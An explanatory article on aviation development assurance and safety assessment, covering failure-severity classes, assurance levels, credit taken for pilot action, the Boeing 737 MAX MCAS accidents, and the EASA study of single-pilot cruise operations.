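# Development assurance when automation replaces the pilot or driver

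## What development assurance is and what it leaves to the human operator

Development assurance is the planned work by which the makers of aircraft and aircraft systems show that they have found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. It is part of certification, in which a manufacturer has to satisfy a public regulator that an aircraft is safe before airlines may fly it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B, defines development assurance as all planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have identified and corrected errors and that the system therefore meets its safety objectives. *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety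 Agency (EASA), contains the same definition almost word for word.

The definition depends on the distinction between errors and failures. An error is a mistake made by a person, such as a designer omitting a case from a specification, a programmer inverting a sign, or a mechanic skipping a step. A failure occurs when a part stops working or works incorrectly. Errors can cause failures, but the two need different defences. Engineers can measure how quickly a pump wears out and plan for it, but a wrong requirement has no wear-out rate and is present in every aircraft of the type from the day of delivery.

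Pilots have been part of the safety argument from the start. The rules for large aeroplanes assume a trained crew that notices failures, corrects some of them and copes with much that the designers did not foresee. When automation replaces the crew, those contributions are lost, and someone has to work out what they were and what could replace them. This requires careful study because much of what the crew contributes appears in the standards only as an assumption.

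### Why testing alone is not enough

The FAA describes the traditional way of finding development errors as exhaustive testing of the system and its components, together with direct inspection and other checks that can characterise performance completely. This still works for a valve or a mechanical linkage. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), which collects industry comments on a proposed rule change and the agency's replies, the engine maker GE Aviation argued that a formal assurance process for simple mechanical systems would add little and might disrupt methods with a good record. EASA agreed that full testing and analysis of such a component can give as much confidence as the strictest development process.

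The old method does not work for software and densely connected electronics. According to the FAA, engineers may be unable to determine all the states that a system and its neighbouring systems can be in, and even where they can, there may be too many tests to run. For example, a controller with forty on/off inputs has 2⁴⁰ input combinations, about 1.1 trillion. A test rig running a thousand cases a second would need about 35 years to test each combination once. Those tests would not cover the order in which the inputs change, which also affects how most software behaves.

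In 1998 a working group advising the FAA was concerned that techniques suited to conventional systems might not give adequate coverage for highly integrated ones. The remedy was to examine how a system was developed as well as the finished product. Developers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and check the design against them. They also check that a fault in one part stays contained there. This work catches errors that testing could easily miss, especially errors in the requirements, since a system built to a wrong requirement will pass a test derived from it. The worse the consequences of a malfunction could be, the more of this work a developer must do.

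### From a hazard to an assurance level

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment. Early in a project, engineers list the functions of the aircraft and each of its systems, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or malfunctioned. For each failure, they typically record the phase of flight, the effect, how it would be detected and how the crew would respond. The assessment is qualitative, and whether the list is complete depends on the engineers' experience.

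Next, the engineers assign each failure condition to one of five severity classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The class determines the highest probability the regulator will tolerate for that condition and the development assurance level (DAL), which ranges from A, the strictest, to E. The table lists the classes and probability limits from the FAA's circular, and its last column gives the DAL that the industry standards assign to each class.

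| Severity class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on flight crew | Highest probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No added workload | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | Slight increase in workload | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin; distress, possibly injuries | Significant increase in workload, or discomfort | 10⁻⁵ | C |
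| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Distress or workload so great that the crew may not perform its tasks accurately or completely | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Each probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect a failure condition to occur over the working life of all aeroplanes of a type by the hours those aeroplanes will fly. For minor conditions the figure is only a reference, and the applicant (the company seeking approval) need not calculate a probability. For the most severe conditions the figure is 10⁻⁹, or one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly without pause for about 114,000 years to reach that total, so nobody can confirm the figure by flying. Analysts calculate it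 from the failure rates of components, which the FAA considers too imprecise for accurate estimates.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on standards for Concorde in the 1960s. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system causes together. Adding up every hazard to compare the total with this ceiling proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps these values because aircraft built to them, using fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well, have had an acceptable service record. It adds that the values are not accident-rate targets.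 The service record comes from airliners with pilots aboard, which matters when applying the same values to aircraft without them.

The severity definitions also refer to the crew. Workload is one of the measures that separate a minor condition from a major one, and a hazardous condition is defined partly by pilots being too overloaded to do their jobs properly. Even then, the applicant should show that the remaining capabilities of the aircraft and crew will keep the hazardous condition from becoming catastrophic. With no pilots on board, the table's column for effects on pilots no longer applies.

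Under the fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single element, component or connection can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. A design in which the failure of one bolt can bring the aircraft down is unacceptable even if the bolt's calculated failure rate is 10⁻¹². The FAA allows narrow exceptions, such as for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree do not happen. Several failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Designers meet the rule by combining techniques such as backup systems, physical separation and margins of strength. Two of the eleven techniques the FAA lists work only through people: warnings that alert the crew to a failure and procedures for the crew to follow afterwards.

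A DAL describes how thoroughly people have worked, not how often a system will fail. In comments that EASA answered in 2017, Boeing warned that the draft could suggest a link between a failure's probability and its DAL. Another commenter, Syiad Al-Duri, explained why the two must be kept separate. A backup can cover for a random failure, which typically affects one item at a time, but a development error can be present in several identical backups and defeat them together, even though no part has failed. EASA replied that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as DAL A. Airbus objected to treating that level as a safety objective in its own right, and EASA withdrew the wording as too controversial for that round of amendments. On either view, level A does not mean that the software will fail less than once in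 a billion hours.

### The work behind the letter

Three industry standards describe development assurance. ARP4754B, which the American engineering society SAE International published in December 2023, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. The European equivalent is ED-79B, and EASA accepts either. The developer plans the project, captures the requirements, checks that they are the right ones and that none are missing (validation), and checks that the design meets them (verification). Requirements that first arise during design need particular care because they introduce behaviour that the higher-level requirements do not include.

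ARP4761A, published the same month, covers the safety assessment that runs alongside development. After the hazard assessment, engineers carry out a preliminary system safety assessment. They draw fault trees, which are diagrams that trace each serious failure condition back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it, and use them to derive failure-rate budgets and DALs for the subsystems. They then do a common cause analysis to find single events that could defeat supposedly independent parts, such as a burst tyre, a leaking pipe above two computers or a bad batch of resistors. Once the design is complete, they use actual failure data in a final assessment to check that the design meets its budgets.

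DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software. It is meant to show that the program does what its requirements call for, responds correctly to abnormal inputs and contains nothing unintended. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62 and level D 26; level E has none. The number of objectives that require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking, falls more steeply, from 30 at level A to 18 at level B and 5 at level C. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise it, so that a reviewer can find code without a purpose or a requirement without a test. This method assumes code that someone wrote from requirements, which trained neural networks do not have. A companion standard, DO-254, serves the same purpose for electronic hardware.

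None of these documents is law, but in practice nearly everyone follows them. The FAA presents its circular as one acceptable way to comply with the regulation, and in it recognises the industry standards as acceptable guidance.

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) observe in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, that current practice has produced safe aircraft although nobody really understands which parts of it make them safe. DO-178C specifies activities and evidence but doesn't state the argument that connects them to safety. They consider such assurance credible only where both the system and its surroundings are predictable. Traditional aircraft meet that condition because their surroundings consist of well-understood physics, simple devices, other computers, and trained and disciplined people. On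 this reading, the method's validity depends partly on the pilot.

### When a pilot's action counts

The severity of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. Engineers may therefore rate a failure as less severe because they expect a pilot to notice and correct it, a practice called credit for operator action. Paragraph 5.3.5 of the circular sets the conditions for this credit.

Before taking credit, the applicant must verify that the aircraft gives the indication the crew depends on, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to carry out the required action successfully and in time. The sensors and logic behind the indication must detect the situation whatever its cause, in every relevant phase of flight and operating condition. The FAA expects the applicant to settle these points with engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists as needed,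 considering service experience and the consequences if the crew acted wrongly or not at all. Complex cases may need simulator sessions or flight tests. Elsewhere in the circular, the FAA adds that the action must not demand exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and that the flight manual must describe it.

The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. So if the crew can recognise the indications and the response does not overload them, the analyst may assume they will correct the problem satisfactorily. If the response is too demanding, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

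Analysts have sound reasons not to assign a probability to human error. A made-up figure would make the analysis look more precise than it is, and the checks used instead require manufacturers to observe real people using real displays. But those checks only establish whether the human response is acceptable. Analysts give every hardware failure a probability, sometimes as low as one in a billion, yet once they accept the human response, they assume it will be correct every time.

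The FAA qualifies the rule by saying that crew action may reduce the effects of a failure but should not replace proper design. Applicants have to consider the danger of relying on the crew too much, and should also work out what happens if the crew reacts late or does nothing. If the consequences would be severe, the circular suggests better warnings and a closer evaluation of the crew's response. The 2024 revision also puts more emphasis on documenting pilot response times. Congress had instructed the FAA to do this in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which crews did not counter the automatic function MCAS as Boeing had assumed they would.

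### One failure, with and without a pilot

An invented example shows how much the credit is worth. A computer pumps fuel between the wing tanks to keep an aeroplane balanced. It malfunctions and keeps pumping to the left, so the left wing grows heavier until, after forty minutes, the controls can no longer hold the wings level and the aeroplane crashes.

If nobody is there to intervene, the failure condition is catastrophic. Its probability must not exceed the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it, so the designers need at least one independent means of stopping the pump. The software is initially assigned level A, which has 71 objectives and requires independent checking for 30 of them.

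With two pilots in the cockpit instead, an amber caution lights up after five minutes, while the imbalance is still small. The pilots follow the checklist, switch off the pump and balance the fuel by hand for the rest of the flight. They have noticeably more to do, but the aeroplane lands normally. The applicant checks whether the sensors catch the imbalance in a climb or a long turn, whether pilots notice this caution among others, and whether they finish the checklist in time. If so, the failure condition is major. The limit on how often the malfunction may occur rises ten-thousandfold, to 10⁻⁵, although the computer does exactly what it did before. A single fault in the computer is now allowed to set off the sequence, and the software starts from level C, which has 62 objectives, 5 of them requiring independent checking.

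Some of the assurance work shifts to the caution light. Unnoticed pumping is still catastrophic, and the FAA requires any catastrophic combination of a failure and the failure of its warning to be extremely improbable. If the computer malfunctions at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the warning may be out of action on no more than about one occasion in 10,000, and its failure must not share a cause with the malfunction. The maker may have to develop the warning to a stricter level than the computer, but this is usually worthwhile because a sensor and a lamp are far simpler to assure. EASA recognises that developers may take a system's architecture into account when they assign levels.

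The pilots have no such limit on their error rate. If they missed or mishandled one warning in a hundred, a computer failing at its maximum allowed rate would lead to crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times what the table allows. To stay within the table, they could make at most one such error in 10,000 warnings. These figures are hypothetical, and two trained people with half an hour to respond might well be that reliable. The safety analysis would not show whether they are, because it assumes that the pilots make the correction.

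### Three kinds of reliance on the human

The standards leave the human to correct failures, do tasks that nobody specified as system functions, and serve as the fallback when automation stops. Only correcting failures has its own rule, the one just described. The other two roles are harder to find because the standards mostly don't state them.

A hazard assessment starts from a list of functions. A function, in the sense EASA adopts, is the intended behaviour of an aircraft, a system, a piece of equipment or an item within it. Conventional automation consists of separate systems with well-defined jobs, such as holding a heading or managing fuel, and Alves and colleagues point out that pilots combine these into a flight. Pilots watch the weather, work the radios, judge which procedure suits the moment and notice when two instruments disagree. The second pilot is there in large part to give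 a second opinion. Pilots acquire much of the knowledge these tasks require through training and experience, and could not write all of it down. Since no system performs these tasks, they have no requirements, no failure conditions and no development assurance level (DAL). A designer who wants to remove a pilot must first specify them. Alves and colleagues began to do this for a cockpit with one pilot fewer and arrived at eleven categories of requirements, which range from monitoring instruments and talking to air traffic control to looking things up in the manual.

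The fallback role differs from correcting a failure because the automation may be working exactly as specified when it hands over control. An autopilot, for example, is designed to disconnect when it receives too many inconsistent sensor readings, and the pilots then take over. According to Alves and colleagues, engineers implicitly treat this disconnection as a safe action, and hazard assessments mostly do not examine it. This claim rests on their experience as practitioners rather than a count of actual assessments, and it predates the current circular. They cite Air France flight 447, which lost its air data in 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft was at high altitude, where the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is thin. The recommended procedure for pilots was to hold pitch and thrust constant. A machine could do the same, but no one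 could certify that as safe, because no way of flying without airspeed data is demonstrably safe. They also cite United flight 232, whose crew lost all hydraulic power in 1989 and steered with the engines alone. A machine might learn to do this too, but a regulator could not approve it in the ordinary way.

So the standards hold people and machines to different rules. A pilot may try whatever seems best in a situation that no one has analysed, but an automated function must stay within the limits its maker has shown to be safe. It can disengage at those limits if a pilot is on board, but otherwise it has to keep flying beyond them. Alves and colleagues suggest lighter certification requirements for such emergencies, with safeguards to prevent makers from using the lighter requirements to avoid difficult cases. The automation must also work for longer. An analysis may assume that a critical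 function has to work only for the few minutes of a landing, but if nobody can take over, it may have to work for the entire flight.

The evidence that engineers can count on the pilot for all this comes from outside development assurance. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which also contains the rules on equipment for the flight crew, lets the applicant assume a qualified crew trained to use the installed equipment. Separate rules on licensing, training and operations make that assumption true, and the guidance for manufacturers expressly excludes them. EASA says that equipment design, crew qualification and operating procedures complement each other and need a proper balance. It admits that the balance has sometimes been wrong, and that design features known to provoke errors were approved in the past because training was expected to deal with them. It also says that pilots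 contribute to safety by assessing changing situations and making reasoned decisions, and that their performance and errors are significant factors in most accidents to large aeroplanes. An automated replacement has no licence, so the manufacturer has to establish about the machine whatever examinations and flying hours used to establish about the pilot.

Makers of road vehicles use a similar scheme. Under the international standard ISO 26262, they list hazards and assign each an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. The level depends partly on controllability, the likelihood that the driver or others involved will avoid harm once the hazard occurs, so the human's help lowers the required rigour more directly than it does in aviation. Drivers, like pilots, show their competence through a licence that the standard does not cover. A driving licence takes far less training than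 an airline pilot's and is rarely specific to one model of car.

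## Boeing 737 MAX: an assumed pilot reaction

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. The aircraft had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. When Boeing rated how dangerous an MCAS malfunction would be, it took credit for operator action, meaning that it expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a false sensor reading set off MCAS and the crews did not respond as Boeing had expected. The crashes killed 346 people.

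Most of the evidence comes from Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the final report on the first crash. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing and the FAA approved the original design. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate.

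### What MCAS did

Pilots raise or lower an airliner's nose with the control column. They also trim the aeroplane by swivelling the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, until the aeroplane holds its attitude without any force on the column. In a 737 they do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor.

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in reshaped housings, and these tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, which means it loses lift. The rules do not allow the control column to become lighter to pull as an aeroplane approaches a stall. According to KNKT, Boeing also needed the MAX to handle enough like the older model for pilots to switch to it without simulator training. MCAS was meant to meet both requirements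 by trimming the nose down when the angle of attack was high.

MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight. That computer read only the sensor on its own side and did not compare it with the other. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated, so the sensor that could trigger MCAS changed from flight to flight.

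In a real approach to a stall, MCAS would have lowered the nose and returned the stabilizer to its previous position once the angle of attack fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer movement at any time with the thumb switches. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A faulty sensor could keep showing a high angle for the whole flight, so MCAS could activate again after every correction by the pilots.

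At low speed, one MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° in about nine seconds. The stabilizer could move only 4.2° nose-down, so two full activations without correction were enough to reach the limit. If the pilots undid only part of each movement, the rest accumulated. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim on a 737, but Boeing had to disable that safeguard while MCAS was operating. The sure way to stop MCAS was to disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches. The pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. They knew these switches from the checklist for a runaway stabilizer, which is one that keeps moving without a command.

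### How Boeing rated a malfunction

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, in a full-motion engineering simulator. MCAS could then move the stabilizer by only 0.6°. Boeing rated an uncommanded activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which airliners ordinarily fly. KNKT reports a rating of "hazardous" for the wider operational envelope. In March 2016, after deciding that MCAS had to do more at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° and kept the rating.

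The investigators' accounts of that second assessment are not fully consistent. Boeing told them that pilots had evaluated the larger low-speed movement in the simulator and judged it only "minor", because a given movement has less effect at low speed. But KNKT states in its analysis that the simulator tests never included a movement of the full 2.5°. Boeing's engineers and test pilots did discuss repeated activations, but considered them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement before the next.

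Boeing gave the NTSB four assumptions on which it had based the assessment:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavier control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
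- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they agreed with the FAA's regulations and guidance. In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would immediately trim away heavy forces after a failure. According to KNKT, Boeing also followed FAA guidance in expecting a response within three seconds. KNKT cites related guidance on autopilots, under which a test pilot must wait at least three seconds after recognising a failure in a climb or cruise before starting to recover. That delay stops a test from relying on unusually quick reactions, but it does not measure how long airline crews take to understand a failure.

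For the simulator test, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would have. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. They could recover with the column alone, and they also had the trim and cutout switches. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to the movement "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

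This choice left out much of what made the real failure hard to recognise. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct the airspeed and altitude readings and to warn of a stall. A falsely high angle therefore sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, and makes the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's, which triggers further alerts. Boeing tested whether pilots could counter a moving stabilizer when little else was wrong, but its "major" rating depended on pilots countering it while several other warnings pointed to different problems.

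### What "major" allowed

The rating first set a probability target. In its analysis, KNKT uses a limit of one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure condition, as in the FAA's severity table. (Elsewhere it gives one in ten million when describing the FAA's 1988 circular, which had only three classes.) Boeing told KNKT that the stick shaker had activated during or shortly after take-off 25 times in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on the 737, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is about one event in ten million hours, a hundredth of the rate allowed for a major failure condition, so a single sensor met the target.

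The rating also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. Only hazardous and catastrophic conditions required a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out the effect of each part's failure. Boeing did not create a specific fault tree for uncommanded MCAS. KNKT believes that a failure modes and effects analysis would have shown that one sensor alone could trigger MCAS. Under the usual scheme, a "major" rating also requires level C software rather than level A.

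Boeing analysed sensor faults in its work on the air data system, which supplies speed and altitude. It considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other, and found this double failure unlikely enough to meet the strictest target. But a single false reading could activate MCAS. KNKT criticises Boeing for not assessing what MCAS would add to the other effects of a faulty sensor.

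If Boeing had rated the malfunction "hazardous", the limit would have been one occurrence in ten million hours. Based on the sensor's long service record, the malfunction's rate is roughly at that limit. KNKT's own estimate for the MAX, based on one failure in about a million sensor-hours, is well over it. KNKT notes that designers generally meet such a target by taking measurements from two sensors.

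A "catastrophic" rating would have required Boeing to make MCAS compare the two sensors already on the aircraft, or to provide some other independent protection. Under the fail-safe principle, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. KNKT found that Boeing could have used both sensors but that the "major" rating did not require it. The rating was "major" only because Boeing assumed the pilots would correct the stabilizer's movement. Without a correction, repeated activations would move the stabilizer to its limit and the aeroplane would crash.

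### What the crews met

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a three-month-old Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, could not establish whether the engineers had tested the sensor properly after fitting it.

On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft's nose lifted for takeoff, and it kept shaking until landing. Alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain reacted within two or three seconds, as Boeing had assumed, but the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to work out what was happening and turn off the trim motor with the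 cutout switches. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta. In the maintenance log he reported the disagreeing instruments, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

The next morning another crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The same warnings began at take-off, and MCAS activated when the flaps came up. The crew soon extended the flaps again and had less trouble for almost two minutes, but then the flaps went back up without any recorded discussion. MCAS trimmed nose-down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time with the thumb switches and kept the aircraft under control. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it aloud,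 and air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes.

After more than five minutes of this, the captain handed over the controls without explaining that he had been repeatedly trimming the nose up. The first officer trimmed too briefly, mostly for one or two seconds at a time, so more of the nose-down trim remained after each activation. The force he needed on the column rose from 65 to 103 pounds, past the regulatory limit of 75. The recording ended one minute after he took control, and all 189 people on board died.

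KNKT found that the captain of flight 610 pulled on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but did not use the trim switches until it had run for ten seconds. At the second activation, he began to trim after eight seconds. KNKT considered the delay understandable because the pilots were responding to the weight of the column and did not know about MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out of the flight manual, and the FAA had agreed, on the grounds that it worked in the background and that existing procedures covered its failure.

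Those procedures were hard to connect with what the pilots experienced. A runaway stabilizer moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but it did not appear because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts*, published before KNKT's final report, lists this alert among those the crews faced, but KNKT found it was not working on the Lion Air aircraft.

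On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text contained a description of the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The FAA left the design in service for the time being and again relied on pilots, who now had better instructions.

Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5° shortly after take-off, 59° above the right one. The stick shaker and other alerts started, and after the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement. When MCAS activated again, he reversed all of the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, moved them. This stopped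 MCAS, but they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The data show two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. All 157 people on board died. These details come from the NTSB, which relied on the preliminary Ethiopian report.

The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. The pilots pulled on the column quickly, but they did not consistently trim away all of the force, and none of the three crews started the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first activation.

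### Would better-trained pilots have coped?

Some pilots drew a different lesson. James Albright, a pilot who writes about flight safety, accepts that how the FAA certifies aircraft deserves scrutiny, but worries in *Case Study Lion Air 610* (2019) that blaming the design may obscure "the need for better pilot training".

KNKT's findings give this view some support. The first officer of flight 610 could not recall the memory items for unreliable airspeed or find the checklist quickly, and his training records already showed similar difficulties. The pilots communicated poorly. The aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had trimmed fully after each activation, not used the electric trim at all, or used the cutout switches. The crew of the previous flight landed safely with the same fault.

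That crew also had advantages. The captain knew from the engineer in Denpasar that the aircraft had a history of instrument faults and a new sensor, and he asked off-duty crew on board for help. Even so, the crew needed 12 MCAS activations to find the switches. The Ethiopian crew found them much sooner and still lost the aircraft. Some of the gaps in the pilots' training were not their fault. The manuals did not mention MCAS, and the course for pilots moving to the MAX did not cover the runaway stabilizer procedure again.

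The argument also has to be judged against the regulations that applied to the aircraft, which require that pilots can counter such a failure without exceptional skill. A design that only the better crews can handle does not comply. On the 737's record of about one false stall warning in ten million flight hours, crews could mishandle no more than one such event in a hundred if the resulting crashes were to stay within the limit for catastrophic conditions. On KNKT's higher estimate for the MAX, the figure is one in a thousand. Crews lost the aircraft in two of the three flights described here. Three flights are too few to give a reliable rate, but training would have had to improve enormously on that result across all the airlines flying the aircraft. Better training would probably have saved some crews, but relying on a single sensor would still have been unacceptable under the fail-safe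 principle.

### Recommendations and reforms

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to revise the 737 MAX safety assessments that assume immediate and correct pilot action, so that they consider every alert the pilots might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other large aeroplanes certified in the United States.
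3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
4. Develop sound methods, with industry and human-factors experts, for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which failure indications matter most.
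7. Require such tools on large aeroplanes.

The fourth and fifth recommendations address the gap in development assurance most directly. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found existing methods of assessing human error unsatisfactory. The NTSB thought it likely that better methods had since become available, but manufacturers did not have to use them. The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to respond within 90 days, and an FAA spokesman welcomed the recommendations and promised a review. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee that KNKT had repeated all seven NTSB recommendations and added 25 of its own. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* includes a statement from Boeing that it was addressing KNKT's recommendations.

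The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with changes to the aircraft and pilot training. Boeing's new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree, so a single false reading no longer starts a sequence that the crew has to diagnose and stop. MCAS now activates only once for each high angle of attack, and pilots can always counter it with the column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft.

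In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document the pilot response times that their safety assessments assume. After two years, the FAA could also no longer certify a new airliner design without an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to deal with first. When that deadline arrived in December 2022, two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

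The FAA's 2024 circular includes the rule on response times in its general guidance. Its conditions for crediting crew action would make it hard to defend a simulator test that left out the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments. But a manufacturer that has justified the expected response may still treat it as certain.

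## One pilot in the cockpit during cruise: the European study of reduced crews

On Lion Air flight 610, the captain held the nose up while the first officer searched for a checklist. Aircraft manufacturers would like one pilot to be able to do both jobs for part of a flight. Their first proposal is extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. A more distant proposal is single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which an airliner would have only one pilot from take-off to landing. Manufacturers approached EASA about both proposals, and the agency commissioned a safety study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the simulator experiments.

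### The two proposals

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. On long routes, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay in the cockpit while the others rest. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would cover such a flight by taking turns to rest. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the procedure. With the autopilot engaged and no trouble expected, the pilots review the aircraft's condition, the route and the emergency procedures. One pilot then rests for two to two and a half hours, and the other ends the rest early if something serious happens.

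Pilots already fly alone for shorter periods while a tired colleague takes "controlled rest". The resting pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and should then stay off the controls for another 20. Under eMCO, a much longer absence would be a planned part of the flight.

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to fly the cruise alone, given some new systems, procedures and training. Airbus presented eMCO in December 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, list eMCO's design aims, which include detecting an incapacitated or drowsy pilot, reducing workload, guarding against errors and allowing a safe lavatory break. Manufacturers did not tell the researchers how they would achieve these aims. The savings are also uncertain, because they depend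 on regulators allowing longer duty periods, and the researchers found no sign of such a change.

### What the second pilot contributes

Two pilots check each other's work. If one repeats a controller's heading correctly but then sets a different one, the other can catch the mistake. An aircraft system could make some of these checks, but not those that involve judgement, such as whether a diversion airport is a good choice. A pilot alone has to check his own work, and whatever caused a mistake may also keep him from noticing it.

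The two pilots also share the work, with one flying while the other talks to controllers and works through checklists. In some emergencies there is no time to wake a resting pilot. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

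Finally, one pilot can take over if the other collapses. The "1% rule" in aviation medicine limits a pilot's acceptable risk of sudden incapacitation to 1% a year, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour over the year's 8,760 hours. The rule is based on the assumptions that a tenth of the flight is critical, mainly take-off and landing, and that the other pilot fails to save the aircraft in one of every hundred incapacitations during that time. Multiplying the three figures gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If there is no second pilot and nothing else can land the aircraft, every incapacitation is fatal whenever it happens, so the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit.

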